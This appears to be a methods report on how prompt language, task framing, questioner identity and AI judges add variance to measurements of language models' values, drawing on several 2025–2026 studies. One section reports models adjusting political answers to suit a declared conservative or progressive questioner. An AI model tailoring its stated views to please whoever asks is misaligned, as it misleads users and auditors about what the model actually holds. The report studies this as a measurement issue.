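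The correlation between the two sets of results is better evidence. Cell averages from the same prompts at the two temperatures correlated at 0.88. Averages from two different sets of ten prompts would correlate at only about 0.58, based on the components in the table. New text written from the same prompts therefore tends to get similar scores. The two correlations suggest that roughly 70 per cent of the within-cell variance comes from the prompts and 30 per cent from chance, although this estimate is based on five models.

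So a single passage gives a poor estimate of a model's neutral point, and even ten prompts give only a rough estimate for one cell.

### Why no fixed correction exists for a language

The effect of prompt language on the neutral point depends heavily on the topic. The language-by-topic interaction is more than six times as large as the language component, so a developer can't measure the shift from prompting in Thai once and apply the same correction to every topic. On public transport, the neutral point in Chinese is 1.2 standardised units closer to the case in favour than the neutral point in Portuguese, and the gap has the same direction in all 11 models. On immigration, the order of the two languages reverses. The widest gap in the study, 1.67 units, is between Arabic and Japanese on democracy.

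Language accounts for an average of 8.1 per cent of the variance on topics that involve values and 7.1 per cent on technical ones, although the team expected a larger difference. Individual topics can differ more, with language accounting for 11.4 per cent on democracy and 2.8 per cent on renewable energy.

The choice of which side to call "for" is arbitrary. The left usually favours migration flows and environmental policies, while the right usually favours national identity and defence operations. A language that shifted answers leftwards on every topic would therefore raise some scores and lower others, and its consistent lean would appear in the table as an interaction between language and topic.

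Amayuelas and colleagues write that swapping the two sides of a topic changes no variance component, which is true if all the topics are swapped at once. Swapping a single topic can move variance from one language term to the other, although their sum stays the same. So neither the 1.01 per cent for language nor a language's average over the 14 topics has any political meaning. Thai has the lowest average partly because its neutral passages are closer to the case against gender policies and to the case against religious practice.

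Their published averages allow a check for a left-right lean. If the cases for gender policies, migration, environmental policies and the energy transition count as left, and those for religion, national identity, defence and security measures count as right, the average leftward shift over these eight topics ranges from −0.12 in Hindi to 0.14 in Turkish. The range would be at least as wide if the shifts on the eight topics were unrelated. So the conclusion that no single correction would work still holds, at least for this rough division into left and right.

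The pattern doesn't obviously follow the values of each language's speakers either. The team compared neutral points with World Values Survey answers on 11 of the topics and found no significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests. But with only 16 languages, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Whether the pattern comes from the languages

The models largely share the same pattern of scores across languages and topics. When the team predicted each model's scores for each language and topic from the average of the other ten models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Without noise in the cell averages, it would be about 0.9. However, Amayuelas and colleagues show that the variance components already imply a correlation of 0.61, so the test mostly repeats information in the table.

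Models could also agree because they answered the same prompts. For each language and topic, all 11 models received the same ten combinations of aspect, frame and stance word, but the combinations drawn differed between languages. In 100 of the 224 language-topic pairs, at least one of the five aspects was missing. The Thai passages on climate change might therefore, for example, deal more with technology and the English ones more with the economy. Any resulting difference in scores between the languages would look like an effect of language that every model shares.

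The team adjusted the scores for aspect and found almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.987. This adjustment doesn't remove the effects of particular combinations, which are much larger. If prompt effects common to all models make up 45 per cent of the within-cell variance, they account for about 40 per cent of the total. Averaging over ten prompts leaves a tenth of that, so as much as 4.0 of the 6.42 per cent for language-by-topic could come from which prompts were drawn. The language terms would still exceed the model terms, but by 2.4 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Using the same ten combinations in every language would largely prevent this problem.

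Translation is another possible source. The non-English prompts use 1,770 short phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 translated once, so every model received the same version of each. A separate AI judge gave 89 per cent of them its top score for equivalence. The stance words did worst, with 94 of the 225 flagged by both of two independent checks. A mistranslated stance word can move the two ends of the scale as well as the neutral passages.

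To see how much such words matter, the team compared synonyms within the same language. Changing the stance word moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. For word choice alone to explain the language effect, it would have to matter considerably more between translations than between synonyms. Only a second, independent translation could settle whether it does.

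Human translations can also change a question's meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) used the official translations of the World Values Survey. One item is about whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model may therefore answer differently in the two languages because the questions are different.

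The scoring method could also vary by language. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26.5 per cent of the variance in an automated sentiment score, but only 5.1 per cent once Żatuchin left out English. The software rated 36 per cent of the English answers as negative and fewer than 1 per cent of the others. English was also the only one of the eight languages in the software's sentiment training data, so the gap might come from the answers, the software or both.

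Amayuelas and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting a new probe in every cell. When they kept only the 1,390 cells where the probe separated the two sides most clearly, the pattern of neutral points hardly changed.

The check against human readers is weaker. Three people rated passages in four languages, and their ratings of single passages correlated with the probe's scores at 0.31 to 0.37. Ratings by two readers of the same English passages correlated at 0.64. The probe matched readers better on topic averages, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, but each of these was calculated across topics within one language. Nobody checked whether readers also see the differences between languages, which are the study's main result.

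### Why value profiles can look the same in two languages

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report a result that seems to contradict this. Ten models completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire in English and in a validated Chinese translation. Each model rated how well 40 short descriptions fit it, and the ratings were combined into scores for ten values such as self-direction, security and power. Each model's ten scores in English correlated with its ten in Chinese at 0.954 to 0.991.

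The correlation is so high partly because the ten values' scores are far apart. The models rate self-direction and universalism highly and power low, and modest shifts between languages don't change that order. Suppose a model's scores vary across the ten values with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each language adds its own independent shifts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two languages is then 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, even though the difference between a value's scores in the two languages has a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 points. A language that raised all ten scores equally wouldn't lower the correlation.

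For neutral points, the part of a model's topic scores that stays the same in every language has a variance of 3.13 + 0.06 = 3.19, and the part that changes with the language has a variance of 6.42 + 1.07 = 7.49. Across topics, a model's neutral points in two languages would therefore correlate at 3.19/(3.19 + 7.49) = 0.30, even if prompts and chance added no noise. With the same language effects, the correlation would reach 0.95 if the topic component were about 142 instead of 3.13.

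The neutral points can show only small stable differences between topics, because each cell's scale lies between the model's own arguments for and against. The questionnaire keeps the ten values on one fixed scale, so the large differences between them remain. It also averages out a lot of noise, because each value score combines several items, five versions of the prompt and ten runs of each.

The two studies also differ in their range of languages. Huang and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, which both have plenty of text for training. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the English and Chinese neutral points on public transport are 1.04 units apart.

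Other questionnaire studies fit the account that individual answers shift with the language while the broad profile stays the same. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models 63 survey items in 11 languages. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as asking the model, in English, to reply as a person from the corresponding country. But whatever the language, the models' answers remained closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

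Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found something similar with 20 models, half of them Chinese. They measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched that of Chinese respondents and that of American respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Questioning the models in the respondents' own language raised the match by only 0.02 on a moral questionnaire, from an average of 0.21, and by only 0.04 on a set of survey questions, from an average of 0.43. The Chinese models, too, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

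Political questionnaires sometimes show larger shifts. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), the average stance over 62 statements was −2.5 in Portuguese and almost zero in Spanish, but the 95 per cent intervals are nearly two points wide and include zero for many of the languages. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when it translated its questions about disputes between countries into Russian, French and Chinese. The size of the language effect evidently depends on the questions as well as the languages, as one would expect if the language-by-topic interaction were large.

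### Individualism in personal advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied the language of requests for advice on personal dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten questions, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts were in English or the language of one of ten countries, and some ended with a sentence naming the user's country. Two AI judges rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the country's average on a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same range, from the ratings. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers.

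After allowing for the model, the dilemma accounted for 27% of the remaining variance and the country for 19% (intraclass correlations of 0.27 and 0.19). These figures come from separate analyses, so they can't be added together or compared with the components for the neutral point.

These figures also describe the gap between the advice and the survey answers, so they are affected by differences between the survey answers. On arranged marriage, the survey value is 1 for Nigeria and 5 for Japan. If a model gave everyone the same advice, rated 4, it would be 3 points too individualist for Nigeria and 1 point too collectivist for Japan. Country would then seem to account for a lot of the variance even though the model had ignored it. To find out how much the advice itself varies, a tester would have to analyse the judges' original ratings, with dilemma, country, language and model included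 together.

The gap varied across dilemmas. It was 1.85 points when a wife asked whether to give up her career and −0.26 when an employee asked whether to challenge a manager. A tester who used only the workplace question would have concluded that the models were slightly too collectivist.

The cleanest test of language compares English and local-language prompts that name the same country. The local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 points towards individualism was not statistically significant. The average shift across the three models was only 0.03 points, so an analysis that estimated a single language effect for all of them would miss these differences and show almost no effect.

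This is an interaction between model and language, which was very small for the neutral points. The evidence for it is thin because the study used only ten dilemmas and a single machine translation, and the p-values for Claude and Gemini (0.017 and 0.034) are borderline at best after allowing for three tests.

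## Experiments that change the task or speaker around the same choice

The framing of a choice can also change a model's answer. If it does, a score from one framing, such as a researcher's direct question, may poorly predict the model's choices in another, such as writing a news article that has to take a side.

### The case for stable values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that language models have coherent values of their own. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between them two at a time. The models had to answer the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with only A or B. The researchers gave each pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, in case the model favoured whichever option came first.

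They then estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. They assume that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome is higher at that moment:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher mean 84 per cent of the time.

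If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices on new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of its preferences on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and their utilities were more similar to one another.

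The team also checked whether the utilities depended on the prompt. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after a long, unrelated software task. The utilities correlated strongly across the versions for both models in these checks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is much better evidence of stability than repeating a single prompt.

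However, every version asks the same abstract question for the same purpose. The "framing" check compares questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?", which in this report's terms is a change of wording. The 92 per cent doesn't show that preferences stay the same across framings either, because it measures coherence within one framing. A model could rank the outcomes differently in every framing and still be perfectly coherent in each.

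### Five tasks, one choice

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences hold when the task changes. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in five settings. In the neutral setting, the model just compares the two options. In the others, it has to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script and choose between the options as part of that task. It can reason at some length before choosing A or B.

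In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, had more objective answers. For each question and each pair of settings, the team tested whether the two settings produced different winners.

Llama 3.3 70B showed a statistically significant difference in 22 of these 60 cells (37 per cent). The team then repeated the experiment on this model with reworded prompts and at other temperatures. Rewording made a significant difference in 3 of 30 cells (10 per cent), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5 per cent).

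Some of the effect of the setting was common to all five models. On the matters of taste, they all favoured the richer countries of the Global North more in the neutral setting than they did on average, and less in the vlog. A shared shift like this doesn't affect the models' ranking, but it means the neutral prompt doesn't give a typical result.

The second experiment applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to 50 outcomes, with separate utilities for each setting. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 across settings, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one comparison between settings.

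These two results are compatible. The rank correlation comes from the differences d between each outcome's ranks in two settings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, the average squared change in rank (d²) is about 17. The square root of that average gives a typical shift of about four places. The correlation stays high because some outcomes are very far apart. Nuclear war and mass extinction, for example, stay close to the bottom in every setting.

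Outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks more easily. Among the 14 outcomes about saving or extending lives in different world regions, the correlation between settings averaged 0.88 overall and 0.71 for the least similar pair.

The 60.8 per cent figure also makes the effect look larger than it is, because an outcome counts if any of ten comparisons shows a significant change. Testing more settings would therefore tend to raise the figure. Only 21.9 per cent of the individual comparisons were significant.

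Mazeika and colleagues have good support for a stable broad ordering. But some of their most worrying claims concern finer comparisons, such as how a model weighs lives in one country against lives in another, and these comparisons are less stable. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings.

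### How far exchange rates move

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other after setting the utility of "no change" to zero. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

When the denominator of a ratio like this is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. Suppose a saved life has a utility of 2 in every setting, and receiving $100 has a utility of 0.25 in one setting and 0.1 in another. The exchange rate rises from 8 to 20, a 2.5-fold change, although only one utility changed, by 0.15. Small denominators can't explain the whole result, since the rate between a life and $1 million or $100 million still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

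The largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest by chance even if the setting had no effect. Computing the same ratio for five repeats within one setting would show how much of the 2.47 is noise. Also, a ratio of utilities shows how many units the model would trade only if ten units are worth exactly ten times as much as one. The result is good evidence against quoting a single exchange rate for a model, but 2.47 is a rough measure of the setting's effect.

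### Why significant cells are not variance shares

The figures for setting, wording and temperature (37, 10 and 5 per cent) show how often a test detected a difference. That depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so the figures are not shares of variance.

Suppose a model chooses Peru over Canada 50 per cent of the time in one setting and 60 per cent in another. With 20 answers per setting, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect this difference about 10 per cent of the time. With 200 answers it would do so about half the time, and with 2,000 almost always. The variance due to the setting is the same in all three cases.

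About 5 per cent of cells should also be significant by chance, so the result for temperature is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. But the test can miss real differences because it pools 105 country pairs, and shifts towards the first country in some pairs can cancel shifts towards the second in others.

A further run by Trhlik and colleagues shows that counts of significant cells can mislead. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without reasoning first, the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41, but the gap between its average ranks for northern and southern countries on the matters of taste varied less across settings, by about 1.3 places instead of 2. Its answers were more consistent, which made small differences easier to detect. On life expectancy, nine of the ten comparisons between settings were significant, even though the model ranked all seven northern countries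 above all eight southern ones in every setting.

The published correlations allow a better estimate. Every ranking of 15 countries has the same variance, so the average correlation between two conditions is roughly the share of rank variance that stays the same, and the remainder is the share that changes. For Llama 3.3 70B, this gives:

| What changed | Significant cells | Average rank correlation | Share of rank variance that changed |
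|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 37% | 0.924 | 7.6% |
| Wording | 10% | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| Temperature | 5% | 0.989 | 1.1% |

The correlations for setting and wording cover the four matters of taste, and the one for temperature covers all six questions. Each share also includes some chance variation. The setting still matters about four times as much as the wording, but most of the variance in the rankings comes from stable differences between countries. This comparison used only one alternative wording per setting and only one model.

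### What a reanalysis could show

The team released the individual choices, the fitted utilities and the code, so another researcher could estimate proper variance components. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score would be each country's wins minus its losses in one repeat. Countries would be the object of measurement. They would be crossed with five settings and two wordings, and the repeats would be nested inside each combination.

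The country-by-setting and country-by-wording components would then be on the same scale, and the variation between repeats would be separate from both. The analysis needs the answers to both the original and the reworded prompts. Trhlik and colleagues published the alternative wordings, so anyone who lacks the answers can collect them again.

To find out whether the setting changes comparisons between models, the researcher would make the models the object of measurement instead. The score could be the gap between northern and southern countries in each repeat, with models, settings and questions all crossed. The model-by-setting component would measure how much the differences between models depend on the task, but with only five models, that estimate would be very imprecise.

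To estimate the noise in the utilities, the researcher could split the ten repeats in each order into halves and fit the utilities separately to each half. Differences between halves within one setting would show the noise, and any larger differences between settings would show the effect of the task.

### Political answers to a presumed questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the task the same and changed the speaker. They gave three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 answers. In the main comparison, they used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

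| How the questioner introduced themselves | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70 to 77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85 to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14 to 43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model. It changed the speaker without assigning the model a persona, since the prompt still asked for the model's own view. Random sampling explains little of the drop, because models usually gave the same answer when the team repeated a question.

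Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. That ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is close to zero. A second analysis gave a ratio of about 13, and after they averaged four runs, one measure of the leftward shift disappeared. The models also had at most 30 points of room to move left and at least 70 to move right. Bućan and colleagues found that starting positions explained a similar imbalance between left-wing and right-wing personas.

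Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models answer as if the questioner leans left when nobody introduces themselves. To test this, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the answer typical of Democrats 75 per cent of the time without an introduction, 87 per cent for a progressive questioner and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When the models described the likely questioner in their own words, 94 per cent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

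This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model that thinks an answer is correct may also expect a researcher to want it. The models' ratings of the questioner's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), just below the midpoint.

Other introductions provide a stronger test of whether models give left-leaning answers mainly to please a left-leaning researcher. If they did, those answers should become much less common when the questioner is someone else. But introducing the questioner as an "ordinary American" moved the answers only 0.035 away from Democrats' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Introducing a retiree moved them 0.032, and introducing a student had almost no effect. Introducing a conservative Republican moved them 0.47. Models therefore adapt strongly to a declared conservative, but these results don't show that their usual lean comes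 from an imagined audience. Törnberg and Schimmel say they have not shown that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

The published averages for these 30 questions also allow a rough split of the variance (eta squared) among six models and six conditions:

| Conditions included | Questioner | Model | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 95% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Without the two partisan questioners | 23% | 33% | 44% |

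As with personas, the shares depend heavily on which conditions the tester includes.

The ranking of models also changes. Of the six models, GPT-5 gave the answers closest to Democrats' when there was no introduction, and the answers furthest from them when the questioner was a conservative Republican.

### Point of view and answer format

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also decline to give a verdict. Another model then edited each story, and the team counted how often the verdict changed.

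Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. This is no more than the share that changed when the models judged an unchanged story again, which was about 8 per cent. Rewriting the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent.

But the second figure reflects more than a change in point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, yet a first-person version that removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3 per cent. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from removing the signs that the text was a post on that forum, where most verdicts favour the narrator.

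The team also kept the story the same but varied how the model had to answer. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on repeated runs, with a disagreement rate of 3.9 per cent, but moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of its verdicts.

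van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the answer format matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested formats on a sample with equal numbers of each of the four main verdicts. Verdicts that blame everyone or no one are the most likely to change, and they make up half of this sample. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blame only the other party, and these are the most stable. To compare the two effects properly, the team would have to reweight the format results or calculate both on the same stories.

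Giving the model only the story, with no instructions to judge it, caused the largest change. It altered 55 per cent of verdicts, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because another AI model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two people who did the same job agreed only 66 per cent of the time. But 21 per cent of the free-form responses contained no verdict, and a test that demands one can't show how often the model would have avoided judging.

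Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that the values five small models favoured in short answers correlated only weakly with those they favoured in long ones. They measured the two differently, using choices between actions for short answers and the order of the arguments for long ones. However, correlations were also weak between long answers with different numbers of arguments, which they scored in the same way.

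### When a different framing is a different question

Variation between framings is error only if the framings should lead to the same answer. To decide whether they should, a tester can ask whether the change in framing gives the model a good reason to choose differently.

Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt gives the model no such reason to change its verdict, so the changed verdicts are error. Asking for an explanation first is harder to classify, because it doesn't change the dispute but may give the model a better chance to think. A tester who cares about a particular product should use that product's format.

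The new tasks in the study by Trhlik and colleagues are harder to classify. A vlog script is in the voice of the user who will present it, so the model may pick the country with "better vibes" to suit the presenter or the audience. Choosing on that basis is arguably different from stating the model's own preference. Life expectancy doesn't depend on who presents the video, so a change in that answer is an error. Factual questions like this are a useful control because they show how much of the variation can't be a sensible response to the task. The gap between northern and southern countries varied by an average of 0.4 places across settings on the factual questions and 1.9 on matters of taste.

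Whether the questioner's identity should affect the answer also depends on the request. If a conservative asks for the model's own view on gun control, the questioner's politics are no reason for that view to change. But if the same person asks which candidate best matches their beliefs, the answer should depend on those beliefs.

Sometimes the change adds relevant facts. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits, the narrator admits to having reacted this way before. A model that then assigns the narrator more blame may be using the new evidence properly. In this report's terms, the edit creates a new situation rather than a new framing.

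*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) altered dilemmas about breaking a moral rule by making the benefits explicit, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close. Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same three changes raised willingness by 8, 11 and 12 points. Giving identical answers to every version would therefore make a model less like these people without making it more reliable.

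People's answers are only a partial guide, since people also respond to things that shouldn't matter. In surveys, for example, answers can depend on who conducts the interview. A better check is to show people both versions side by side and ask whether the two deserve the same answer. If most say yes, the tester can treat the framings as a random facet and average over them. If most say no, the tester should treat framing as a fixed facet and report a separate score for each version. As with types of dilemma, the tester should decide this before seeing the models' answers.

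## Variance added by the AI judge that scores the answers

Testers can simply count a model's picks when it chooses between A and B, but they usually have an AI judge score free-text answers, as Fu and colleagues did with political comments. Another tester could reasonably have chosen different judges, so the judge is a facet, like the situation and the wording.

Suppose a model advises Maya to tell her brother that he was brave to sing, and to say nothing about the high notes. One judge might rate this advice 70 for honesty because everything Maya would say is true. Another might rate it 30 because she would avoid answering his question. The advice is the same, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from the judges.

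### Where the judge enters the score

The judge adds its own effect, j, to the score equation, along with interactions with the other sources:

score = μ + m + s + p + j + mj + sj + pj + other interactions + run

Some judges give lower scores than others on everything (j). A judge may also give higher scores to one model's style, such as long answers with many caveats (mj), or unusually low scores on medical dilemmas (sj). The tester writes both a request to the model and instructions to the judge. Here p refers only to the wording of the judge's instructions, and pj means that rewording them changes one judge's scores more than another's.

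When the same judge scores every model, the components j, sj and pj shift all the models' scores together and don't affect their ranking, but mj does. In the invented honesty example, the variance between models is 4. If V(mj) is 2, a test with one judge has a generalizability coefficient of at most 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, even with unlimited dilemmas, wordings and runs. Three judges would raise the limit to 4/(4 + 2/3), or 0.86. As with a single wording, a tester with only one judge can't detect this variance.

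### How much judges disagree about the same answers

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026) estimated several of these components under the name "total evaluation error". The main test used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each answered 36 risky requests, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer was safe. Each judge assessed every answer eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

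The interaction between item and judge was the largest source of variance in single verdicts, at 43.9 per cent. The judges broadly agreed on how many answers were safe but disagreed about which ones. Temperature and the wording of the instructions each contributed less than 5 per cent.

An item here is a request together with one model's answer. The interaction between judge and item therefore mixes two effects, because some judges score certain topics more strictly and some score a certain model's style lower. Only the second effect would change a ranking of models. Since the four models answered nearly the same set of requests, a reanalysis could separate the two.

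These shares are for single verdicts. Averaging changes them, as it does for whole-test scores, because it divides each variance component by the number of pairings averaged over. Messing's design has 141 × 3 = 423 item-judge pairings but 5 × 3 = 15 wording-judge pairings. An item-by-judge component of 44 therefore adds 44/423, or 0.10, to the variance of the average. A wording-by-judge component of 1 would add 1/15, or 0.07, about two-thirds as much.

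Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7 per cent. Doubling halves every term that involves items, so those terms must make up about 77 per cent of that variance. The other 23 per cent would remain however many items the tester added, so adding items could cut the standard error by at most about half. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106 per cent. These projections leave out differences in the judges' overall severity, because Messing treats the judges as fixed.

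In a further check with three newer, stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the item-by-judge share of the variance was 60.6 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for the original three. This suggests that the disagreement isn't just a weakness of the cheaper judges. It doesn't prove that the newer judges disagree more often, because a share can also rise when other sources of variance shrink.

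The exact shares also depend on the scale. The item-by-judge share of the variance in single verdicts rises from 44 to 87 per cent on the log-odds scale, and it is the largest on both scales. Judges called about 94 per cent of the answers safe, and neither item-by-judge share would apply to a test with a different mix of safe and unsafe answers.

The variance a judge adds also depends on the format of its answers. Messing had the original three judges assess free-text answers on political topics, first by rating how conservative each answer was from 1 to 5, and then by choosing between two answers. The judge and its interaction with the items accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in ratings but about half of the variance in choices. The question also differed somewhat between the two formats, so the format may not explain the whole increase.

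Much of the disagreement in the choices came from judges favouring answer A or answer B, and had little to do with politics. In a pilot, the judges picked the answer labelled B about 81 per cent of the time, and still did so 66 per cent of the time after Messing balanced the order. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose answer A in 5 to 15 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71 per cent. Messing argues that a tester who finds gaps this large should fix the scoring method, because a wider confidence interval wouldn't help.

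### Why adding situations can make an interval less trustworthy

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true average in 95 per cent of repeated studies. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items, then extends the interval by 1.96 times the result on each side of the observed average. This leaves out any error that affects all the items alike, such as the error from a judge that scores every answer too low.

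Suppose single honesty scores have a variance of 50, and judges differ in severity with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. The tester picks one judge at random:

| Dilemmas | Standard error from the usual formula | Actual standard error | Intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.35 | 2.03 | 27% |
| 2,500 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 11% |

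Adding dilemmas makes the estimate slightly more accurate, but the interval around it shrinks much faster than the error does. The interval therefore misses the true average more often.

Messing found the same pattern in simulations based on the political ratings. The usual interval contained the true average in 45 per cent of simulated studies with 20 items, but in only 5 per cent of those with 2,000. Using three wordings and allowing for the variance between them raised the figure to about 52 per cent. Adding three judges raised it to about 84 per cent, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended level. Messing had rescaled the variances so that wording, judge and temperature mattered equally, so the simulations show how the intervals fail, but not how often they do so in practice.

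Using the real data, Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of one wording, one temperature and one judge as a separate study, and checked whether its interval contained the average over the full design. Messing ran the same check on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. There the third factor was the model taking the test, and each interval was checked against the average for its own model.

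| Data | Understatement of the standard error | Usual intervals that contain the average | Corrected intervals that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political ratings | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The intervals that most understated the uncertainty did not miss the average most often. MMLU scores changed little with the wording for two of the three models, so even intervals that were much too narrow usually contained the average. In the political ratings, the judges differed so much that half of the intervals missed. The target for the judged data was the average of the same three judges, so this check can't detect a bias that all three share.

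Using more judges and wordings reduces the error, but the gains soon become small. For the safety items, three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost of using one of each. Five wordings, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as one of each, and cut the error by only a further 3 per cent. All 50,760 verdicts cost about $12, so at that price the design with three wordings and three judges would cost about 30 cents, although longer answers and stronger judges would cost more.

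### Seven judges, one set of texts

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) used more judges and finer scales. Seven models from different developers scored the same 1,946 transcripts on 13 measures, with identical instructions. The transcripts are of company executives answering analysts' questions. They are about business, not AI, but some of the measures are values, such as integrity and respect. The object of measurement is the transcript, and the models are the judges.

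On average, consistent differences between transcripts made up only 34.4 per cent of the variance in scores. Differences in the models' overall severity made up 33.4 per cent. The remaining 32.2 per cent came from differences in how the models scored particular transcripts and from chance. These two sources can't be separated with one run per transcript.

| Measure | Transcript | Judge | Left over |
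|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Respect | 20.6% | 45.9% | 33.4% |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |

The figure for integrity may be low partly because of the transcripts chosen, since executives at large companies probably all try to sound honest in front of analysts.

Averaging the seven models' scores helps more with rankings than with absolute scores. For integrity, the average has a generalizability coefficient of 0.76 but a dependability coefficient of 0.51. The average could rank the transcripts fairly well, but a rule such as "flag every company below 0.6" would depend heavily on which models the tester chose.

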